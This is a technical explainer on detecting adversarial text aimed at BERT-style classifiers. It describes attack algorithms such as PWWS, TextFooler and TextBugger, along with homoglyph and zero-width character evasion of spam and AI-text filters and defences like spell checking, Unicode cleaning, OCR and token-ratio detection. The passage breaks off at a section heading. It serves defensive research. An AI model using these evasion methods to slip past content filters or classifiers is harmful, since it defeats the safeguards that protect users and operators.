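# Detecting adversarial text without spell checkers or synonym dictionaries

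## Adversarial text and how detectors are judged

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sports or business for a news story. Most classifiers in this field are neural networks, and many are versions of BERT or RoBERTa, two pretrained language models that developers fine-tune for a particular task. They do well on ordinary text, but changing a few letters or swapping a few words for near-synonyms can often change their answer, even when a human reader would judge the text as before. Researchers call such an altered text an adversarial example and the classifier under attack the victim model. A detector is a separate program that tries to spot the altered text before anyone relies on the victim model's answer.

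*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a RoBERTa classifier rates the phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. When "smart" becomes "impertinent" and "sweet" becomes "odoriferous", the same classifier rates the phrase negative with 56.3% confidence.

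Write $f$ for the victim model, $x$ for the original text and $x'$ for the altered one. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require two things of an adversarial example:

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \epsilon$$

Here Sim scores the similarity of the two texts from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest score the attacker will accept. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, also require $f(x)$ to be correct. Without that condition, an edit that changed the classifier's answer from wrong to right would count as an attack.

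Anyone can check the first condition by running the classifier. The second is much harder to check. Jin and colleagues compute Sim with another neural network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers and compares the lists. A high score doesn't guarantee that a person would see the same meaning, and "meaning preserved" describes the attacker's aim better than the typical result. In the romantic comedy example, "impertinent" matches "smart" only in the sense of a smart remark, and "sweet" doesn't refer to smell when it describes a film. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) describes an earlier test in which people saw an even mix of real film reviews and reviews altered by one popular attack. They picked out the altered ones 69.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

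Attacks differ in how much text they change at once. Character-level attacks add, drop or swap letters and symbols inside words. Word-level attacks replace whole words. Tonni and colleagues show both on a review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". A character-level attack turns "graced" into "gaced", while a word-level attack produces "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike". Sentence-level attacks paraphrase whole passages or change their style, for instance by rewriting a social media post in a biblical register. Researchers have studied these much less, and Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) leave them out of *RTD-Guard*, saying they seldom succeed and stray too far from the original meaning.

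### How a word-level attack works

The attack on the romantic comedy is called PWWS, for probability weighted word saliency. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, designed it to work as follows, with $y$ standing for the correct category:

1. Measure each word's importance. The attack replaces the word $w_i$ with an "unknown" token and records how far the victim model's probability for $y$ falls. Ren and colleagues call this drop the word's saliency, $S_i$.
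2. Look up candidates. WordNet, a large lexical database of English, supplies a synonym set for $w_i$.
3. Try every candidate. The attack runs the victim model on the text with each synonym in place and keeps the one that does most damage, that is, the one that lowers the probability of $y$ by the largest amount, $\Delta P_i$.
4. Put the words in order. Each word gets the score $\phi(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i$, where $\phi$ is the softmax function, which rescales the saliencies into positive weights that add up to one.
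5. Swap words from the top of the list down, and stop as soon as the victim model's answer changes.

The stopping rule explains the odd confidence figure in the example. Two swaps moved the phrase just past the boundary to "negative", so the attack stopped without changing "playful". Zhu and colleagues treat this as typical of adversarial examples, which tend to sit just past the boundary between two categories, where another small change can move them back.

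Other attacks keep the loop and change its parts. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) make this point in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, which sorts the components of attacks instead of whole attacks. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, measures each word's importance by deleting it. It then takes up to 50 candidate replacements from the word's near neighbours in an embedding space, a numerical map of the vocabulary that its makers adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. It discards candidates that have a different part of speech or lower the sentence's similarity score too much. If any of the remaining swaps flip the answer, TextFooler picks whichever of those is closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it makes the most damaging swap and moves on to the next word.

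The attack in *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses no synonym list. It hides a word and picks a replacement from BERT's predictions for the gap, and it can insert extra words in the same way. The attack in *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also relies on BERT's predictions. According to Roth and colleagues, replacements chosen this way fit their context better and are seldom rare words, but they take longer to generate, and the attacker can't store them for reuse because they depend on the surrounding text. DeepWordBug, from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), is the character-level attack that recurs most. It ranks the words and makes small spelling changes to the top ones. It cut the accuracy of one type of word-based network by 68% on average across eight datasets.

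Most tests of detectors use the same few collections of text. IMDB consists of film reviews with a median length of 161 words, and Yelp of restaurant reviews with a median of 152; in both, the classifier has to tell positive from negative. AG News contains short news items (median 44 words) on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The romantic comedy comes from SST-2, a set of much shorter film review excerpts. Yoo and colleagues ran four word-level attacks on BERT classifiers and recorded how often each succeeded and how many times, on average, it had to run the victim model per text:

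| Attack | Source of candidates | IMDB: success, runs | AG News: success, runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet | 97%, 1,681 | 57%, 362 |
| TextFooler | Adjusted word embeddings | 99%, 558 | 81%, 334 |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | 64%, 455 | 14%, 122 |
| TF-adj | As TextFooler, with stricter limits | 11%, 298 | 5%, 56 |

TF-adj, in the last row, is TextFooler with the minimum sentence similarity raised from 0.84 to 0.98 and the minimum word similarity raised from 0.5 to 0.9. These tighter constraints cut the success rate on IMDB from 99% to 11%, so much of TextFooler's success seems to come from a loose standard for what counts as the same meaning.

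### Why defenders reached for dictionaries

The obvious defence against altered words is to reverse the changes with a spell checker or the synonym dictionary the attacker used. A spell checker turns "gaced" back into "graced". WordNet lists "smart" and "impertinent" as synonyms of each other, so a defender who looks up the suspicious word will find the original among the candidates. Attackers expected this defence early on. Ren and colleagues excluded misspellings from PWWS and wrote that a spell check in front of the classifier could easily remove them.

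Dictionaries also spared defenders from collecting attacks, because a synonym table can be made without them. The main alternative was adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the victim model's training data. Mozes and colleagues object that this usually requires knowing the attack in advance and retraining the model from scratch. However, their own detector, which swaps rare words for common synonyms, still relied on some attacks, because they set the cut-off for "rare" with the help of texts they had attacked themselves.

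*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough idea of how strongly these two kinds of attack shaped the field. Its summary of methods that identify or correct altered text has 17 entries, and 11 of them address these attacks. Four of the 11 cover misspellings, five cover synonym substitution, and two cover what the table calls "substitution based" attacks. Of the other six entries, four deal with word changes in general, one with a mixed collection of attacks, and one with backdoors, which are trigger words that an attacker plants during training.

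The methods are counted here by the attacks they target, not the tools they use. For example, one of the misspelling entries is a neural network that learns to recognise garbled words, and one of the synonym entries compares the predictions of several reference models without using a thesaurus. Still, according to the survey, much of this work is limited to attacks that use synonyms or misspellings.

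### Detecting, correcting and retraining

The same 17 entries mix jobs that should be kept separate. A detector gives a yes-or-no verdict on a text without changing the text or the victim model. A corrector rewrites the text so that the victim model might get it right. Robust training changes the victim model so that the swap no longer affects its output. The survey lists the Synonym Encoding Method, for example, as a way to identify perturbations, but the method gives every word in a cluster of synonyms the same code before the text reaches the victim model. This makes the model more robust but doesn't flag any text as suspect.

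Whether it is enough to detect adversarial text, or the classifier must also label it correctly, depends on the use. Yoo and colleagues consider a company that runs a classifier over reviews to learn what its customers think. Adversarial reviews reflect the attacker rather than the customers, so including them would distort the results even if they were labeled correctly. The company should discard them, and a detector is enough for that. Robust training also takes a lot of computation and often lowers accuracy on clean text.

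Correction can also count as successful when it restores the victim model's prediction but not the original text. Mozes and colleagues tried DISP, an older system based on BERT, on the altered romantic comedy text. It replaced "impertinent" with "little" and left "odoriferous" unchanged, yet the victim model returned to the correct label, "positive", at 79.3%.

### Access and queries

An attacker with white-box access can see inside the victim model, including its gradients, which show how small changes to each part of the input would affect the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs. TextFooler and PWWS are black-box attacks, but they need the model's confidence scores as well as its final answer, because they use drops in those scores to choose each word swap.

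Detectors also differ in whether they need access to the victim model's internals. A business that rents a classifier over the internet can't inspect its internal values, so it can't use a detector that depends on them. Zhu and colleagues sort existing detectors by whether they need adversarial examples to train on, white-box access, or a large number of queries, where a query is one run of the victim model on one text. A detector that deletes each word in turn and checks how the output changes needs around 160 queries for an IMDB review of median length, while Zhu and colleagues' method needs two for a text of any length.

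### Scoring a detector

Most detectors compute a suspicion score and flag every text above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate is very informative without the other. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector flags 10% of clean texts, then report the true positive rate, which Zhu and colleagues call TPR10. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) instead sets the true positive rate at 90% and reports the false positive rate.

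F1 combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are adversarial:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{true positive rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{true positive rate}}$$

Precision and recall, the two components of F1, are easy to confuse. Yoo and colleagues define the true positive rate, another name for recall, as the fraction of true adversarial samples "out of predicted adversarial samples", which is the definition of precision. Their numbers still match the usual meaning of true positive rate. In one test they report a rate of 48.7%. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts and a 10% false alarm rate, that gives a precision of 83% and an F1 of 61.4%, the same F1 they report.

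AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random adversarial text a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Because AUC averages over all false positive rates, two detectors with similar AUCs can perform very differently at a particular rate. Yoo and colleagues tested two detectors on TextFooler's attacks on SST-2. The frequency-based method of Mozes and colleagues had an AUC of 73.6%, and a method based on how improbable the text is under a language model had 73.1%. At a 10% false positive rate, the frequency-based method caught 60.8% of the attacks and the language-model method caught 31.7%.

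F1 also depends on the share of adversarial texts in the test set. Most published F1 scores come from sets that are about half adversarial. Yoo and colleagues also tested their detector on IMDB with TF-adj attacks and about nine clean texts for each adversarial one. Its F1 fell from 95.0% to 73.7%, although it caught 98.8% of attacks in both tests. The share of adversarial texts in real traffic may be far smaller. Suppose 100 texts in 100,000 are adversarial and a detector catches 90% of them at a 10% false positive rate. It will flag 90 attacks and 9,990 clean texts, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. A 10% false positive rate is a lenient standard, and Yoo and colleagues say the field should tighten it.

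Standard tests also leave out attacks that failed to change the victim model's answer. A real attacker can't always tell which attempts will fail, and a company that tallies reviews would want to discard failed attacks as well as successful ones. When Yoo and colleagues included the failed attacks, their detector's AUC barely changed for TextFooler and PWWS, which rarely fail, but dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adj. Some of those failed attempts are nearly identical to the clean originals, so there is very little for a detector to find.

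## Altered spelling: what spell checkers catch and what can replace them

People read "folish" as "foolish", but a classifier with a fixed word list treats it as a generic "unknown" word and loses the criticism. BERT splits unfamiliar words into smaller fragments instead, but that doesn't protect it. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) tested a BERT classifier that labelled 90.3% of sentences from film reviews correctly. A simulated attacker added, dropped, swapped or mistyped one letter per sentence, trying every option until the answer changed. Accuracy fell to 45.8% with one altered letter and 24.6% with two. People still found the original sentiment intact in 48 of 50 altered reviews, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

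### How an edit-distance checker works

Norvig (2007), in *How to Write a Spelling Corrector*, explains the standard method with a program of about half a page. Its word list comes from 1.1 million words of text, which contain 32,192 distinct words, and the program counts how often each one occurs. It then handles each word of a new text as follows:

1. If the word is in the list, leave it alone.
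2. Otherwise, generate every string one edit away, where an edit deletes a letter, swaps two neighbouring letters, replaces a letter or inserts one. Keep the strings that are in the list.
3. If none of them is, do the same with strings two edits away.
4. Choose the most frequent word among those that remain. If nothing remains, leave the original as it was.

A word of $n$ letters allows $n$ deletions, $n-1$ swaps, $26n$ replacements and $26(n+1)$ insertions, so the number of strings one edit away is

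$$n + (n-1) + 26n + 26(n+1) = 54n + 25$$

The misspelling "somthing" has eight letters, so the formula gives 457 strings, but 15 of them are duplicates. Replacing a letter with itself gives "somthing" all eight times, and doubling a letter produces the same string whether the copy goes before or after the original. Of the 442 distinct strings, only "something" and "soothing" are in the word list, and the program picks "something" because it is more common.

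Making two edits to "something" produces 90,902 strings, far more than one edit does. The developers of After the Deadline, an open-source spell checker, found that generating these strings took most of the running time. They had little reason to search further, since the right word was within two edits in 96% of cases and exactly three edits away in another 1.5%.

Norvig's program corrected 75% of the misspellings in one test set and 68% in another. Some of its mistakes come from treating all edits as equally likely. It turns "adres" into "acres", one edit away, when the writer meant "address", two edits away. Others come from gaps in the word list. The program turns "auxillary" into "axillary" because the list lacks "auxiliary".

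A corrector like this can also detect adversarial text. The simplest rule flags any text in which the corrector changes a word. A more selective rule runs the victim model on the text before and after correction and flags the text only if the two answers differ. This ignores harmless typos but requires a second query.

### Correctors that learn from misspellings

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers replaced the edit rules with neural networks and clusters. *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016) builds on the observation that people read jumbled words easily as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Its network receives each word as its first letter, its last letter, and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" produce the same input. The network processes the whole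 sentence and predicts the correct word at each position.

Pruthi and colleagues put such a network in front of a classifier and trained it to recognise 10,000 words. It also needed a rule for words outside that vocabulary, which made up 5.25% of the words in their test reviews. They tried three:

- Pass-through hands the word on unchanged, misspelt or not.
- Neutral replaces it with "a", a word that carries no sentiment.
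- Background hands it to a second network, trained on a larger collection of film reviews with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

The table shows how BERT performed when each version, or After the Deadline, corrected the text first. The error rates come from texts in which the researchers altered every word of four or more letters, except very common ones.

| Corrector | Words wrong after correction | Accuracy, clean text | Accuracy, one letter altered | Accuracy, two letters altered |
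|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Network, pass-through | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Network, background | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Network, neutral | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The background rule recovered the most words, but the neutral rule protected the classifier best. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with what they call sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can get from the corrector divided by the number of altered inputs tried. With BERT as the classifier, sensitivity was 30.3% for pass-through, 14.7% for background and 11.3% for neutral. If the corrector turns most of an attacker's misspellings into "a", the attacker has few distinct texts left with which to fool the classifier.

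The neutral rule does more harm on texts full of names. On the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it cut BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89.0% to 84.0% because it overwrote correctly spelled names.

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gives the same code to words that could be mistyped the same way, instead of guessing the original word. For example, "aut" could be a typo of "at" or "aunt". The method links any two of the 100,000 most frequent English words that share a possible typo, then groups linked words into clusters. It replaces each word with the most frequent member of its cluster. An unlisted string takes the code of the most frequent word it could be a typo of, or becomes a blank if it matches nothing. Developers then train the classifier on the encoded text.

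Large clusters make typos harmless but also erase distinctions the classifier needs. Jones and colleagues balance the two by choosing the clustering $C$ that scores highest on

$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C), \qquad \mathrm{Stab}(C) = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B(w_i)|$$

Here $\rho(w_i)$ is the frequency of the word $w_i$, and $|B(w_i)|$ is the number of different codes its typos can map to. Stab is therefore highest when all typos of a word share one code. Fid penalises clusters that merge several frequent words. With $\gamma$ set to 0.3, the algorithm starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that raises $\Phi$ most, until no merger raises it.

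This gives a guarantee that a spell checker can't. With one typo allowed in every word, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 misspelt versions. The encoding reduces the versions of most test sentences to fewer than nine, so Jones and colleagues could run the classifier on all of them. Averaged over six tasks, it classified 71.3% of texts correctly in every possible version. BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' network in front of it managed at most 35.3%, even though the attack searched only a tiny fraction of the versions. However, the encoding lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 86.2% to 76.1%. The method also still depends on a word list, and it makes a classifier more robust but doesn't flag texts.

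### What a commercial spell checker caught

All these tests used spelling changes alone. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack that mixes them with word replacements. For each important word, the attack tries five edits and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. The options for "foolish" are an inserted space ("f oolish"), a deletion ("folish"), a swap ("fooilsh"), a similar-looking character ("fo0lish", with a zero) and a word of similar meaning ("silly").

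Li and colleagues then ran the altered texts through a context-aware spell checker from Microsoft Azure, which stopped many of the attacks. On IMDB, the success rate against sentiment classifiers from Google, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook fell from 70–100% to 21–32%. On a collection of toxic comments, it fell from 58–82% to 15–43%. DeepWordBug, which makes only spelling changes, did worse against the same five sentiment classifiers after correction, succeeding 10–16% of the time.

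DeepWordBug was the weaker attack even before spelling correction, with success rates between 35% and 68% on IMDB. Word replacement explains part of the gap between it and TextBugger that remained after correction, because the spell checker corrected fewer than 10% of those replacements. The checker did best on inserted spaces in the IMDB texts and on deletions in the toxic comments, where it corrected fewer than 40% of swaps. TextBugger used word replacement less than most other edits because it chose edits for their effect on the classifier, regardless of whether a spell checker could correct them. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could use more word replacements, so the success rates after correction probably understate what a determined attacker could do.

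### Why word lists fail

A spell checker doesn't catch the change when "silly" replaces "foolish", because "silly" is a correctly spelled word. Norvig's program also misses ordinary typos that form real words, such as "where" for "were", because it accepts every word in its list. Checking the context can help with a phrase like "They where going", where the grammar is wrong. It helps much less with "silly", because the new sentence is still good English.

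Spell checkers also flag names, slang and technical terms that are spelled correctly. In Pruthi and colleagues' reviews, 5.25% of words were outside the vocabulary. At that rate, a 161-word film review would contain about eight unknown words before any attack. A longer word list reduces these false alarms but misses more typos. Norvig's list includes "wonted" and "planed", so his program doesn't correct them when the writer meant "wanted" and "planned".

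Real typos are common too. Li and colleagues examined 1,000 texts, half of which they had attacked, and found that 34.5% of all the errors were there before the attack. A detector that flags every misspelling would also flag many texts that nobody had attacked.

Edit-distance spell checking also depends on the writing system. With an alphabet of $k$ characters, a word of $n$ characters has $(2n-1) + k(2n+1)$ strings one edit away. Everyday Chinese uses roughly 3,500 characters, and many Chinese words have two, so a single two-character word has 17,503 candidates. One edit can replace half of such a word, so the candidates include many real words unrelated to the original. Chinese also has no spaces between words, so the checker must first find where each word begins and ends.

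Some attacks leave the text looking the same. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character a computer can display, contains many homoglyphs. *Data interference* (2025) describes these as characters that look the same or nearly the same but have different numbers. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are one such pair. Unicode also includes zero-width characters, which take up no visible space.

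An edit-distance checker can repair one or two homoglyphs in a word, because each counts as a single replacement, but it fails when an attacker changes most of the letters. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, compared the three-character sequences in attacked texts with those in the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity was 0.118 with homoglyphs and 0.000 with zero-width characters. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) found that in Uzbek, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, homoglyphs can pass a dictionary check.

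Attackers can use homoglyphs and invisible characters outside the laboratory. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, sent altered spam to real phones and kept only the changes that survived delivery, which included both kinds of character. All the spam filters they tested, including phone apps and online services, were vulnerable to altered messages.

### Cleaning up the characters

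Unicode attacks are the easiest to undo, and undoing them takes no word list. The Unicode standard defines normalisation, a procedure that converts different encodings of the same character into one form. It can combine an "e" and a separate accent into "é", or turn the extra-wide letters used in East Asian text into ordinary ones. It doesn't turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because the standard treats them as different letters. A defender needs a table of homoglyphs to do that.

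*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-generated text, describes a full cleaning procedure that replaces homoglyphs from a table, simplifies quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces. The procedure adds negligible computing time and worked as a defence on incoming texts. Applying it to the training data was counterproductive, because it removed altered examples the detector could have learned from.

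Shill and Nandi measured how much it helps to clean altered text before running nine detectors of AI-generated text, each set to flag 1% of clean human writing. After they inserted zero-width characters, one detector flagged 98% of the human texts. Cleaning brought that back to 1% and restored 97% of the attacked texts exactly. For homoglyphs, cleaning returned the share of AI texts caught to between 86% and 104% of its normal level, depending on the detector. Detecting adversarial text is a different job, but the result should carry over because cleaning happens before any model processes the text.

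A larger table of homoglyphs was worse overall. Shill and Nandi's table has 47 entries, while Unicode's full list has 1,861 that map to basic Latin letters and symbols. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the smaller table. But it also altered 15% of clean texts, compared with 3%, and made four of the nine detectors flag more human writing. One of its entries changes a capital "I" to a lower-case "l".

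Cleaning also removes the evidence of an attack, so a defender who wants to detect attacks should compare the text before and after cleaning. Shill and Nandi mention an earlier system that does this and passes the differences to a classifier. The crudest version would flag every text that the homoglyph table changes. On their collection, it would have a false positive rate of about 3% with the small table and 15% with the full list.

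Another option is to flag any word that mixes letters from different scripts, such as a Latin word with one Cyrillic letter. This requires only the script of each character, which Unicode supplies. It misses words written entirely in look-alike letters from another script, and it misses the zero in "fo0lish" because digits don't belong to any one script. It would also raise false alarms in languages like Uzbek, where ordinary documents mix the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets.

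The cleaning procedure's accent stripping damages French or Vietnamese text, and its deletion of invisible characters can break Persian spelling and some emoji. The procedure also doesn't reverse synonym swaps. In Shill and Nandi's tests, texts with swapped synonyms had a similarity to the originals of 0.689 before cleaning and 0.688 after.

### Reading the text as an image

Homoglyphs and invisible characters work because a computer processes character codes while a person sees shapes. A defender can remove this difference by drawing the text as an image and converting it back with optical character recognition (OCR), the technology that turns scanned pages into text. If two texts look identical on screen, OCR produces the same output for both. Developers can also train a classifier directly on the images.

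An image model covers look-alike characters that no table lists, but it has to run on every text, which takes far more computing than cleaning up characters.

Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, found a weakness. They added small accent marks to letters, chosen by trial and error to confuse the model. The marks are visible, but people can read past them. When people judged whether 12 such sentences were toxic, between 80% and 99.5% of them gave the right answer on each one. The models did much worse with only five marks per text:

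| System | Score, clean text | Score, five accent marks |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment classifier behind OCR | 87.6 | 31.8 |
| Translation behind OCR | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| Translation directly from images | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question answering from individual characters | 67.6 | 5.0 |

The scores measure different things, so only the drop within each row is meaningful. With only two marks per text, the toxic comment classifier did worse than chance.

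These results test OCR as a way to repair text, but it may work better as a detector. On clean sentences, the OCR output matched the input almost perfectly, but with five accent marks it differed by about 12 edits. A detector that compares the OCR output with the original characters would probably pick up a difference that large. Stripping accents, as the cleaning procedure does, would undo this attack with much less computation.

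*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) represented each character by its appearance, so that similar-looking characters had similar representations inside the model. It also tested training the model on attacked text and using rules to recover the original characters.

### Models that read characters or bytes

A model that reads individual characters, or the bytes that encode them, has no word list and never meets an unknown word, but it can be more vulnerable to misspellings than a model that reads whole words. Pruthi and colleagues found that one altered letter cut the accuracy of a character-based network from 70.3% to 32.6%, while a similar word-based network fell from 79.2% to 58.6%. Every misspelling of "beautiful" is a different input to the character-based network, so an attacker can keep trying until one works. The attacker has few options against the word-based network because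 it treats nearly all of those misspellings as the same unknown word.

Those were small networks from 2019. The question-answering system in the last row of the table above uses CANINE, a larger pretrained Google model that reads individual characters, and it had the biggest drop of all, so reading characters isn't enough to make a classifier robust.

Byte-level models look more useful as correctors. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* uses one called ByT5 to repair scanned text full of homoglyphs, which a dictionary does little to fix. A byte-level model can learn such repairs from examples of damaged text, but it runs more slowly than a model that processes words or parts of words, because it has to handle several times as many units.

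Salman and colleagues got better results by combining models that split text in different ways. A misspelling that gets past one model often fails against another. Earlier research they cite found that whether an attack works on both models depends more on how they split text than on their design. Training on attacked messages protected a single model well against similar attacks but much less against homoglyphs. The most robust combination included a model trained this way and flagged a message even when only a minority of the models classified it as spam. This rule catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so Salman and colleagues recommend different settings for traffic such as bank messages, where false alarms are harmful.

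### Counting word fragments

Most current language models split text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. A frequent word usually gets its own token, while an unusual string breaks into several short ones. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* notes that changing one character can turn a word into a completely different sequence of tokens. This is part of why these models handle misspellings badly, but a detector can also measure the unusual split.

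*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) divides the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens and flags the text if the result is too low. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o's tokeniser splits a 613-character passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts each letter three places along the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

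The test set contained about 20,000 English prompts and some 100,000 disguised versions of them. The disguises included ciphers, reversed text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. With thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokeniser, the method classified 99.7% to 99.9% of the texts correctly. It adds almost no computation, because a language model has to split the text into tokens anyway. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, separated the original prompts from the disguised ones less clearly.

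The thresholds don't work for Chinese or Arabic, where ordinary text also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest first using the older GPT-2 tokeniser to recognise text in these languages, since it often splits a single character into more than one token. For example, it splits a three-character Chinese greeting into six tokens.

The high accuracy applies to texts disguised from beginning to end, but an adversarial example may contain only one or two misspellings. Each misspelling adds a few tokens, and an attacker could add 81 to the 613-character passage before its average number of characters per token fell below GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92. For partly disguised texts, Zychlinski and Kainan apply the test to a small window of tokens, five in their example. This could still miss a single typo. If "folish" splits into three tokens and sits between two five-letter words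 of one token each, the window contains 19 characters, counting the space before each word. That is 3.8 characters per token, which is above the threshold. A narrower window might catch the typo, but it would also flag rare names and technical terms, which split into short tokens too.

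## Synonym dictionaries and clusters as detectors

Defences against altered spelling miss synonym swaps, such as "silly" for "foolish". To undo a swap, a defender needs a list of words that might have been in the original. Some methods use such lists to rewrite a text before classifying it. Others reword the text and check whether the classifier's answer changes.

### Where synonym sets come from

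The PWWS attack uses WordNet, a database that represents each sense of a word by the set of words that share that sense (Miller, *WordNet*, 1995). A word with several senses therefore belongs to several sets. One set contains "good", "right" and "ripe", as in "the time is ripe". A program that looks up all synonyms of "good" will get "ripe" even when the text is about a good film. WordNet had more than 166,000 pairs of words and senses in 1995. It covers nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but leaves out prepositions and other function words, and it has little technical vocabulary.

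Word vectors are the other common source. A program reads a large collection of text and gives each word a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. But opposites also appear in similar contexts. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive".

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found a quick way to reduce this problem. Their procedure takes finished vectors and moves them to minimise a cost with three parts. Write $d$ for the distance between two words before the move and $d'$ for the distance after it, where distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. With the settings they used, the cost is

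$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max(0,\, 1 - d') \;+\; \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d' \;+\; \sum_{\text{neighbours}} \max(0,\, d' - d)$$

The first sum pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles, and the second pulls synonyms together. The third penalises separating words that started out close, which preserves the information about meaning already in the vectors. The procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". TextFooler and several other attacks take their candidates from these counter-fitted vectors.

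The new neighbours no longer include opposites, but some aren't synonyms either. "Expensive" has "afford" as a neighbour, and "British" has "London" and "BBC". Mrkšić and colleagues had 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, so the average word appears in fewer than one synonym pair. Most of its neighbours are still there because they occur in similar contexts.

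### Giving synonyms the same code

The Synonym Encoding Method uses counter-fitted vectors to remove the differences between synonyms before the text reaches the classifier. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, build the code table once for the whole vocabulary:

1. Sort the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word.
2. Take the next word that has no code yet and find its neighbours, which are the 10 nearest words within a distance of 0.5.
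3. If any of these neighbours already has a code, give the word the code of the closest one. Otherwise, the word becomes its own code.
4. Give the same code to every neighbour that doesn't have one yet.
5. Repeat until every word has a code, then train the classifier on encoded text.

If "expensive" comes up first in its group, "costly" and "pricey" both become "expensive", and an attacker gains nothing by swapping them. Starting with frequent words makes the codes common words, and it made the classifiers more robust than a random order did. Clusters can grow by chaining, because a word may take its code from a neighbour that took it from a third word, so two words with the same code can be more than 0.5 apart.

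On IMDB, PWWS cut the accuracy of an ordinary BERT classifier from 92.3% to 40.7%. With the encoding, accuracy was 89.5% on clean text and 89.3% under attack. A genetic attack, which combines and mutates altered texts over several generations, had the same results. On Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions on ten topics, the encoding raised accuracy under PWWS from 34.3% to 66.8%, compared with 76.2% on clean text.

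Wang and colleagues built the clusters from counter-fitted vectors and made every attack choose its synonyms from the same vectors, even PWWS, which normally uses WordNet. The encoding would then have erased many of the swaps, so the results are much weaker evidence about an attacker who takes words from elsewhere.

Merging words could also erase distinctions the classifier needs. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced a random 10% of the words in AG News texts with arbitrary words from the dictionary, and an ordinary classifier lost only 2.4 points of accuracy. This is weak evidence, since scattered random errors differ from permanently merging two words. Accuracy on clean IMDB reviews fell from 92.3% to 89.5%, which is a more direct measure of the damage.

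The encoding neutralises substitutions but does not detect them. A developer could detect them by running an ordinary classifier alongside the encoded one and flagging any text on which they disagree. However, this would flag at least 2.8% of clean IMDB reviews, because the accuracies of the two BERT classifiers differ by that much.

### Replacing rare words with common ones

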